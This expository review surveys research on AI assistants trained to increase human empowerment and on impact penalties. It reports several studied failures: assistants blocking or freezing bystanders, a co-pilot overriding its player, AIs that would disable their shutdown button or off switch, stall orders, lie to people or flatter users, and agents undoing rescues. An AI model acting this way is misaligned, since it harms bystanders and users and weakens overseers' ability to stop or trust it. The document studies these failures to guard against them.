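A few research groups have trained assistants to increase someone else's options, which provides some evidence on whether such assistants help, hoard options or get in the way. The idea is older than the training methods. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) reports that in 2017 Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics with a combination of three rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high.

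### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for Assistance via Empowerment), gave an assistant this reward:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers the ordinary requirements of the job, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much that estimate counts.

In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person who wanted to reach a particular square of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted. The researchers compared it with assistants that guessed the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre with a block on every side, a guessing assistant did best if it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. The person then always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success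 rate fell to 50 per cent if the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, and to 55 per cent if neither of its two candidates was right. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the real goal, and the person waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further clues.

The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. This supports part of the case for optionality, since a wrong guess about what someone wants can be worse than no guess. But when the goal is easy to identify, an assistant that doesn't guess takes more steps than it needs to.

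### The co-pilot that hovered

The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. An AI co-pilot received the player's commands and could override them, but it had no information about the site's location. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live play, so as a proxy, Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how much their final positions varied.

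Variance can come from noise as well as from control, as with the bus that stops at random. The researchers acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise everywhere. In the grid test, the proxy occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

Twenty people played 50 games with each of two co-pilots. They landed 17 per cent of the time with a co-pilot rewarded only for the game, and 33 per cent with one also rewarded for increasing their control, as measured by the empowerment proxy. They said the second co-pilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the second co-pilot and 3.6 with the first, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the second co-pilot steadied the craft and took away some of their sideways steering.

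The best value of c, the weight on the optionality proxy, was 0.001, in a range from 0.00001 to 10. When c was too high, the co-pilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing ends the reward from the proxy, because a landed craft has nowhere left to go. The successful co-pilot had a large reward for landing and a small one for keeping the craft manoeuvrable. The study therefore supports optionality as a minor term in a reward that already describes the task, whereas Cannell and others propose a much larger role for it.

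### The helper in the hallway

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques rewarded an assistant only for the choices open to another agent, called the leader. They tried three measures of choice, including a count of the states the leader could reach within a set number of steps and the entropy of those states. They tested the assistant in small grids with doors and dead ends, then in games of foraging and tag. It often did about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate.

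In one grid, however, an assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the hallway leading to the leader's goal. It did this because it measured her options by how many squares she could reach in those few steps. In up to three steps, an agent can reach 25 squares on an open floor, counting the one it stands on, but at most 7 in a hallway one square wide. An assistant that looks three steps ahead therefore calculates that the leader will lose most of her options when she enters the hallway, and it can prevent that loss by standing in the entrance.

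The failure depended on the horizon and on how heavily the assistant discounted the future. An assistant that looks far enough ahead can account for what lies beyond the hallway. But when the researchers tested the variance proxy from *AvE* in the same setting, it led to blocking at horizons of both 3 and 12 steps. They say their own method has no strict guarantees.

### Measuring the influence people actually have

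Simulating random futures is less useful in more complicated worlds, because random behaviour rarely achieves anything. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, instead uses effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the older quantity potential empowerment and notes that recent papers do not always distinguish the two.

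The method trains neural networks to recognise which later states go with which earlier ones. One network sees the person's current action and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

If knowing that someone turned left raises the probability of a later state from 1/4 to 1, the ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. The average number of bits is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state, and the assistant learns by trial and error to increase it.

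In the grid from *AvE*, the new method and the old one did about equally well with two blocks, though the new one learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, the old method did worse than an assistant acting at random. The researchers also tested assistants in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program that imitated human play in place of a person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward and 5 with the *AvE* assistant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the pair scored only slightly higher with the new assistant (8.4) than with a random one (6.0).

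In one episode, one pot was nearly full and another was empty. The trained assistant waited for the human player to put an onion in the empty pot, then added one too. Following the player's lead made the player's action matter more, whether or not it was the quickest way to make soup.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment E and the average reward J that a person achieves. For a long enough horizon,

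√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions and e is about 2.72. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward that the theorem guarantees, although quadrupling E only doubles that minimum. The proof assumes that a person can eventually reach any state and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals aren't spread like that, since people care about careers and not about the patterns on a keypad.

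The researchers accept that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. Having a child, for example, limits a couple's choice of holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might hack its reward, and that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective to hold back a political opponent.

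### Turning text into a training signal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as someone types. Such assistants often write too much, and a programmer who accepts a long block then has to fix the part the assistant guessed wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

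Their method starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the actual continuation was, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying these in turn gives the probability of the first one, two, three and four tokens as 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036. With a threshold of 1/16, or about 0.06, the method keeps the first three tokens and trains the assistant to write those and stop. It doesn't need human ratings or a guess about the program's purpose.

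The connection with empowerment is that predictable typing carries little information. If X is the programmer's next token and F is the later text, then, given the text so far,

I(X; F) = H(X) − H(X | F) ≤ H(X)

The researchers use H(X), the unpredictability of the next token, as an upper bound on the programmer's effective empowerment. They estimate it from the probability that the language model gives to the token. Text whose probability stays above a threshold is predictable, so typing it would not empower the programmer, and the assistant should write it for her.

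This measure leaves out most of what people mean by having options. In the researchers' model of the task, the later text always contains the token that the programmer typed, so H(X | F) is zero and her empowerment is just how hard she is to predict. A document records its author's keystrokes, so it inflates the measure in the same way as the log file in the prisoner's cell. The choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name may be hard to predict, and so count as empowerment, even though it doesn't change what the program does. If most programmers forget to check for empty input, a language model will confidently predict the omission, and the assistant will learn to keep writing past a point where the programmer needed to stop and think. The measure also doesn't capture whether she finishes the program or can still change it later.

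These gaps did little harm because the assistant only imitated passages that the researchers had already selected and never searched for ways to raise its score. This method puts almost no optimisation pressure on the measure, so its success does not show that the measure would remain reliable if an AI were optimising for it.

### Eighteen programmers

In simulations, another language model, Gemma, played the programmer. The 2025 version of the paper reports that Gemma's success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 per cent higher with the new assistants than with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. Gemma had also written all the training programs, so the assistants had learned to predict the same programmer they were helping. The advantage remained when a different model played the programmer.

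The researchers then recruited 18 people. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, as published at ICML in 2026, reports that 78 per cent of participants preferred the new assistant and that the acceptance rate for its suggestions was 31 per cent higher.

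The 31 per cent is a relative figure. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other's. Each participant saw about 208 suggestions from the new assistant and 333 from the other, and so accepted roughly 17 and 21 respectively. The new assistant's suggestions were also about half as long. People seem to have liked being interrupted less, which is a real improvement in a coding assistant. In the simulations, limiting an untrained model to ten tokens brought its acceptance rate close to the new assistant's in some cases but solved fewer problems, so brevity probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. The human study did not include that comparison. Ellis and colleagues also chose the threshold and the rival assistant after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer both, and they tested only competitive programming problems.

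Users' preference for an assistant is weak evidence that it empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show whether programmers keep their skills or come to depend on the assistant.

### The person in the corridor

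All of these assistants served one person or agent. Where anyone else was present, as in the games of tag, the researchers treated them as adversaries and did not measure what the help cost them. Yang and colleagues added a second person, the bystander, in a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. They compared a trained assistant with one that acted at random:

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

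Here J is the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. This test is fairly lenient when a random assistant also gets in people's way, because the trained assistant can then pass and still leave the bystander worse off than with no assistant.

The researchers generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids. Boxes trapped the user at the start, while the bystander had a clear path to a goal. Their rewards were independent, so both could succeed. The assistant had one of four levels of capability. It could push neighbouring boxes, push and pull them, move any box from a distance, or move any box from a distance and also freeze the bystander for four steps. One objective was the user's empowerment, calculated over the next three steps. The other, called goal inference,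 rewarded the assistant for making the user likely to reach her goal, which the researchers let the assistant see.

Assistants pursuing the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistants' capability. Under goal inference, the range was 49 to 96 per cent. The first version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (November 2025), tested only empowerment and similar objectives. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has results more favourable to empowerment. Harm to bystanders looks like a general risk of serving one person, but empowerment, the broader objective, caused it less often than goal inference. The percentages don't measure how much each bystander lost.

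Freezing the bystander raised the assistant's score under goal inference but not under empowerment. This is probably because holding him still a few squares away hardly changes where the user could be after three steps, but can keep him out of a narrow passage she needs to reach her goal, and goal inference scores the assistant on her arrival. The result depends on the layout. In a grid that the researchers designed by hand for the first version, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment did learn to freeze the bystander.

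In another hand-designed grid, the harm arose without any conflict between the two people. The assistant freed the user from a corner by pushing a box into a hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Its objective gave it no reason to choose the harmless method or to pull the box back afterwards.

### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 variations of the hallway grid, with the goals and keys in different places. The original objective disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The rate was much higher than in the 400 generated layouts because all 110 grids shared the same narrow hallway. In the four exceptions, the goal was inside the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box across.

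With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 affected layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only her. The researchers point out that whether this is a failure depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. Someone who buys a wheelchair robot wants it to help her, while the people she shares a corridor with want it to leave them room. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in a hospital.

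### Weak optimisers and strong ones

The assistants in Disempower-Grid trained for about three minutes on a single graphics card. They could move boxes and sometimes freeze people, but they could not build a keypad, hide a password or talk anyone out of wanting to leave the hallway. The user and the bystander followed fixed rules and could not have changed their minds. The assistants in the other grids were similarly limited, so we can learn little from their good behaviour about what an AI would do if it could use such loopholes.

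The failures are more informative because they appeared under very little optimisation pressure, but some may come from limited capability. If an assistant blocks a hallway because it looks only three steps ahead, a more capable one could look further. Greater capability might also reveal more ways to help the user without hurting anyone. But an assistant scored only on the user's options would still have no reason to choose them over a harmful way that scored slightly higher.

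Of these experiments, the hovering co-pilot comes closest to testing what happens when an AI optimises a measure of optionality harder. The researchers increased the weight on a rough measure of optionality, and past a certain point the co-pilot stopped the player from landing. Raising a weight is different from making an AI better at searching, and a true empowerment measure might have behaved differently from the variance proxy they used. Still, Byrnes predicts this failure for an AI that values people having options more than using them, and it appeared even in a simple video game. The researchers could correct it by choosing a smaller weight because they could see the spacecraft hovering and knew that the player wanted to land.

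## Can a better measure of human power remove the known failures?

The hovering co-pilot, the hidden passwords and the room full of keypads all involve measures that researchers chose for other purposes or because they were quick to compute. Heitzig and Potham instead designed a measure of human power as a goal for AI. They published a first version in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A year later, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they derived most of the measure from axioms. Their work is the most developed attempt so far to turn human power into a complete objective.

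### From one goal to a score

The objective starts with C, the chance that a person would attain a particular goal if she had it. A goal is any set of states of the world, such as all those in which she works as a nurse. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise,

C = γ × (average of C at the next step)

where γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. To work out the average, the AI predicts what she would do if she wanted that goal, what other people would do, and what the AI itself would do.

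Under one axiom, C is zero exactly when she has no chance of reaching the goal. This helps with several earlier failures. Money behind a password she would never guess adds practically nothing to her power. An AI that would always stop Ana from flooding her quarry can't count the lake among her options. A student who is certain to choose nursing still has power over other careers, because the AI calculates what would happen if she wanted them.

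Her power, in bits, combines all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Someone who can be sure of getting any one of four careers has 2 bits of power, as under Klyubin's measure. A neutrality axiom gives every goal equal weight, so that designers can't favour the goals they approve of. Under another axiom, unreachable goals add nothing, so an AI can't gain by adding impossible ones to the list.

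Setting ζ above 1 expresses a preference for reliability. If ζ were 1, four goals with a 50 per cent chance each would count as much as two certain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which gives the four uncertain goals a total of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits, against 1 bit for the two certain ones. An AI maximising this measure would then have no reason to replace the two certain goals with the four uncertain ones.

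As a side effect, this preference rewards the AI for making people's lives more predictable, even without giving them any say. Suppose a lottery will assign the student one of four careers, whatever she does. Her score is log₂(4 × (1/4)²), or −2 bits. If the AI made her a nurse, her score would rise to 0. Letting her choose would raise it further, but where that takes a lot of resources, the AI can still gain by choosing for her.

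The next formula combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum measures disempowerment because each person adds less to it as her power grows. Under the axioms, adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the score, and moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves it. This prevents an AI from scoring well by creating one very powerful ruler. It also gives the AI a reason not to trap the bystander in the hallway, provided it counts him as a person.

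The last formula adds up future periods and averages over uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here γᵣ is the AI's own discount rate, t counts the steps ahead, and E is the average over possible futures. If η is positive, periods of low power weigh heavily. With η = 1 and no discounting, 0 bits today and 10 tomorrow score worse than 2 bits on both days, because total disempowerment is 1 + 0.001 in the first case and 0.25 + 0.25 in the second. This discourages an AI from leaving people with little power now in order to give them much more later. A positive ρ similarly discourages gambling with people's power. The axioms also allow formulas that ignore or favour such swings, but Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious ones.

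The AI picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term human power it expects the action to lead to, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest Q. With βᵣ = 5, an action whose Q is one bit higher than another's is 32 times as likely to be picked. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to undesirable levels.

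The 2025 version tested the idea in one small grid, where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The assistant in the earlier hallway experiment had instead blocked the leader's path.

### Shorter menus and second thoughts

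Channel capacity never falls when someone gets another option. Heitzig and Potham's measure can fall, because people make mistakes with long lists. They model a person who picks the option she wants out of k with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Her power is then log₂(k × C^ζ), which is highest when k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. A list of 400 water tariffs would give her −0.1 bits, slightly worse than having no choice at all.

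The result is an improvement, but 19 options may still be too many. With 19, she gets the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a menu of four. The measure still scores the longer menu higher, at 2.4 bits compared with 1.6. Designers could raise ζ to 3, which would shorten the best menu to about ten options and raise her success rate to 69 per cent. The length of the best menu depends even more on β, and an AI that assumed β = 6 would offer her about 400 options.

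In the same model, an AI has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B, and each of her answers is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The AI acts only if she gives an order and then confirms it a set number of times, and it starts again if her answers conflict. With γ = 0.99, her chance of attaining her goal, discounted for the delay, is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The AI will therefore probably ask once, which reduces the risk of carrying out the wrong order from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Confirmation helps with slips but not with misunderstandings, because someone who has misunderstood the situation will confirm her mistaken order.

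That calculation assumes that the AI cares only about her power when she asks. An AI that also counts her later power has a reason to stall, because an irreversible action ends her choice. Heitzig and Potham argue that it will obey eventually, since otherwise she could not attain her goal at all, but the wait could be long. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99, a choice between two outcomes that the AI will carry out m steps from now is worth log₂(2 × 0.99²ᵐ) bits, which stays above zero for 34 steps. An AI that valued future power almost as much as present power could gain by making her wait about that long, if it could commit to acting at the end. At γ = 0.999, the wait could be ten times longer. Even so, this is much better than an AI that puts off Ana's lake forever.

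### One person's last choice

The formula for combining people's power protects those who have very little. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1/N to total disempowerment, where N is the effective number of goals she can attain. Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain two goals, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI leaves Ana with only one, she adds 1, and the total exceeds 1 however many goals Ben can attain.

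More generally, gains to k other people who start with one bit each can never make up for taking someone's last bit, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects Ana when one other person stands to gain, and with ξ = 3, it protects her when up to seven others do. With more people than that, the protection can fail. For example, with ξ = 1 and two others, the total starts at 1.5, and the AI can reduce it by taking Ana's last choice if each of the others ends up with more than four options.

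Protecting her against gains to eight billion people would take a ξ of about 33. But someone with 2 bits would then count 8.6 billion times less than someone with 1 bit, and the AI would devote nearly all its effort to whoever had the least power, even if it could hardly help them. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

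### Which goals go on the list?

The neutrality axiom causes problems when the list includes useless goals. For example, an AI could sort the 400 tariffs into 20 groups of 20. If the customer picks a group as reliably as she then picks a tariff within it, her score for the same tariffs rises from −0.1 bits to 4.8 bits. The choice between four careers, with the same rate of mistakes, scores 1.6 bits.

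Designers could prevent this by listing "an affordable water supply" as one goal instead of 400 tariffs. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive such a list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data on individuals. But the AI would then rely again on a learned idea of what matters to people, and it could exploit the errors in that idea. Heitzig and Potham warn that mistakes or manipulation could distort the list, for example by splitting some goals into many more variations than others.

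The proposed alternative is to treat every state of the world as a possible goal. Designers would then not need a list of goals, which they could get wrong. But each tariff and each pattern on a keypad would count as a separate goal, so the keypad loophole would remain.

### The failures that Heitzig and Potham expect

An AI with this objective would usually disable a button that destroys it. The objective counts the AI's help as part of people's power, so destroying the AI would permanently reduce that power. The AI is more willing to let people pause it. A working pause button adds one bit to a person's power, because she can choose whether the AI runs, but she loses its help while it is off.

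In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, a person's power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps its pause button working only if it expects her to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven. However, their calculation raises her power to a fixed exponent, whereas the objective uses power itself as the exponent. Under the objective's own formula, with ξ and η set to 1, a 10-bit gap in power lowers the limit to about one step in a thousand. Each further bit of help roughly halves that limit, so people would find the AI harder to pause as it became more useful.

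Changing a parameter can help here, but it has drawbacks. An AI that gave weight only to people's present power would leave both buttons working, but it would also give someone the means to ruin her own life tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to avoid making people dependent on it, and perhaps to leave them a way to stop it. Somebody would have to choose that probability, and an AI that assumed too small a chance would behave much as before.

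The AI might also gain more power than the people it helps. For example, if it does scientific research and shares the results, it may be the only one able to understand some of them. No choice of parameters discourages this, because the objective has no term for the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when human power is also rising. It would matter if the AI's estimates were wrong, because people would then need enough power to correct it.

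The AI might also mislead people about one another. Suppose 50 fishermen share a lake, and each will respect a quota only if he thinks the others do. An AI could falsely tell each of them that everyone else is complying. They would then all comply, the fish would survive, and everyone would have more options. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the AI's own predictions. That would discourage this lie, but not a false claim about the number of fish.

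They also worry about "wishful thinking", in which the AI comes to rely on a convenient but inaccurate model of the world. For example, if the AI's estimate of β rises from 3 to 6, a person with 19 options appears to gain 1.7 bits, although nothing has changed for her. Designers could train the model only to predict accurately and never reward it for high scores. But the AI would still tend to pick plans that the model overestimates. No setting of ζ, ξ or η can remove this regressional failure, though choosing less aggressively can reduce it. Heitzig and Potham call for outsiders to try to break the whole design.

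### Keeping every option and losing one's judgement

Suppose an AI talks the student into nursing. The other three careers are as attainable as before, so she still has 2 bits. The measure gives every goal equal weight whatever she wants, so the AI gains nothing directly by changing her mind. In this respect the AI is safer than Cannell's, which could raise Ana's score by talking her out of the lake. But it also loses nothing by changing the student's mind, so it has no reason to leave her judgement alone.

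This danger motivates Mitelut and colleagues' case for preserving agency. They doubt that people have biological or psychological defences against losing agency this way, so they want AI systems to increasingly evaluate whether an interaction leaves people with control over their future. The remedy is awkward because the system that might be manipulating someone, or a similar system, would have to judge whether that person was still in control.

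*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes measuring the loss as what a person could have achieved without the adviser minus what her choices now achieve, with both judged by her original values. The paper analyses people whose goals stay the same while their power to achieve them declines. It leaves for future work the case of people who keep their power but whose goals change. Judging these people by their original values would be difficult, because the measure would count a loss when someone gave up a prejudice after hearing a good argument.

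*Who's in Charge?* looks for such effects in real conversations. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition concerns people's judgement and actions, not how many options they have, so a millionaire can be disempowered while a prisoner is not. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write her comment to the planning authority, then send it although it doesn't express her view. The definition counts her as disempowered even though she could have written the comment herself.

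Heitzig and Potham's measure could partly capture two of these three harms. False beliefs and badly drafted comments make people less likely to attain their goals, so they reduce C if the AI's model of human behaviour includes them. The measure does not capture changes in what people value, because it treats all goals alike.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for each of the three kinds of distortion. The researchers could not observe people's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a user hands moral decisions to the AI. More than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient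 test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Claude had most often flattered users or confirmed what they already believed, and had seldom invented facts. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development.

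Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018 per cent. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because people may regret something without telling the chatbot, or never notice the harm. The researchers detected no cases in which users' value judgements had actually become distorted. But their method relied on users recognising the harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret, so the harm that Heitzig and Potham's measure misses is also the hardest to detect in practice.

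The potential for disempowerment also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 more from 52 volunteers, and similarly found that people increasingly handed personal judgements and decisions to AI between 2023 and 2026. Many did not realise how often they did so, and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis.

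Asking users whether they are happy with an AI would miss much of the problem. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied, so her consent is not evidence of autonomy. It proposes looking at how she reached her decision, including whether she had real alternatives and could have disagreed. This would be a better guide to autonomy, but it needs much more information about her than counting attainable goals does.

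*Who's in Charge?* also tested whether an ordinary training signal would discourage disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such answers and used a standard preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Picking from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. A developer could also penalise the AI when users express regret, but the AI could reduce expressed regret by persuading people that they had made the right choice. In the study's data, most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

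## Is optionality safer as a limit on an AI than as its goal?

An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective would keep working to raise people's power for as long as it ran. An impact measure instead leaves the AI with an ordinary task and penalises it for closing off possibilities along the way. Researchers developed these measures mainly to prevent side effects, meaning damage to things the task doesn't mention. Nobody could list everything a robot should avoid knocking over while carrying a box across a room. But most kinds of damage reduce what is possible afterwards, so a penalty on lost possibilities might discourage them without a list.

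### A vase on the shortest path

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is how far the world has departed from a baseline state, and β is the weight on that departure. Earlier methods asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Once a task requires one irreversible step, that penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much has become unreachable:

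d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x of the world. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach x from its current state s, and R(s′; x) is how easily it could reach x from the baseline state s′. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a robot has to walk the length of a room that is two squares wide and five long, with a vase in the middle of its row. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. Walking through the vase takes four steps and scores 6, while going round it takes six steps and scores 4. With no other penalty, the robot breaks the vase.

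A state of this room consists of the robot's position and the vase's condition. The robot can stand on nine squares while the vase is whole and on all ten once it is broken, which makes 19 states. The robot can reach all 19 until the vase breaks, and only ten afterwards. Breaking the vase gives d = 9/19, or about 0.47, and going round gives 0. If the penalty applies once, the direct route is worth 6 − 0.47β, so the robot will go round when β is above about 4.2.

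If furniture blocked the way round, the robot would have to break the vase or stay put and earn nothing. It would break the vase if β were below about 12.7. A designer who wants the robot to spare the vase where possible, but still finish the job, needs a β between 4.2 and 12.7. To choose β, the designer needs some idea of what the errand is worth compared with the vase, so the penalty reduces the number of value judgements required but doesn't eliminate them.

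### Random goals in place of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of extra goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation. For each extra goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ, the most reward it could expect for that goal after taking a particular action. The penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

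The method divides this penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts the product from the task reward. Suppose there are three extra goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. An action that changes these scores to 10, 4 and 13 has a penalty of 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, or 0.3 after dividing by 30.

The agent never pursues the extra goals, which Turner and colleagues chose at random. They reasoned that an action that spoils many unrelated goals will probably also spoil the one the designers failed to write down. Five random goals were enough to stop an agent from wedging a crate into a corner. Instrumental convergence is useful here because it lets a measure detect damage to people's aims without anyone having to specify those aims.

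The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it discourages an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If an agent is about to be switched off and does nothing, it will be unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a test with an off switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled it, while an agent also penalised for gains left it alone.

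That agent also had to look several steps ahead. Suppose an extra goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount rate of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If shutdown is two steps away, an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, which is worth 249. Comparing one step of action with one step of inaction therefore gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing the results after several steps of inaction gives a penalty of about 250.

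Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains as well as losses can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change. For example, a water manager that built a better treatment plant might be penalised for having made itself more capable.

### What would have happened anyway?

The result also depends on the baseline. With the obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated errand. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Agents with the starting-state baseline took the plate off the belt, whether they used relative reachability or attainable utility. The researchers call this interference.

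Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used the same restaurant for what amounts to a direct comparison between optionality as a goal and as a limit. Their agent earns an additional reward for being able to carry out tasks that someone might set it later:

β × D × Σ F(i) × γ^nᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes up, nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need for it, and γ is slightly below 1. D spreads the reward over the agent's run. In this form, having more options always earns the agent more reward, and the agent took the customer's sushi.

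The second version replaces nᵢ with the larger of nᵢ and the number of steps an imaginary agent would need if it had done nothing so far. By default the customer eats the sushi, so the imaginary agent can never complete a task that involves it. Such a task then adds nothing to the reward, whatever the real agent does, and the real agent left the plate alone. Agents using either version avoided a vase on the shortest path. The researchers also proved that in a world without chance, doing nothing earns the highest possible additional reward under the second version, so the agent has no reason to interfere with anything except to do its task.

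Larger worlds require a neural network to estimate the rewards. With one, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per run, but the agent still broke the vase in about one run in eight. The proof is also hard to extend to worlds where events happen by chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10 per cent of visits, the agent should let it fall on those visits and leave it intact on the rest. To do this, the agent needs to know whether the visitor would have knocked the vase over on a particular visit, and the researchers do not know how to work that out outside a simulation.

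Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline creates another bad incentive. In a variation of the restaurant, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a departure from the baseline on every remaining step. Agents with most versions of the penalty lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt. This is called offsetting. An AI rewarded for curing a dying patient could have a similar reason to undo the cure.

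The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current world with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty counts each effect once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed the sushi, vase and box tests with this baseline.

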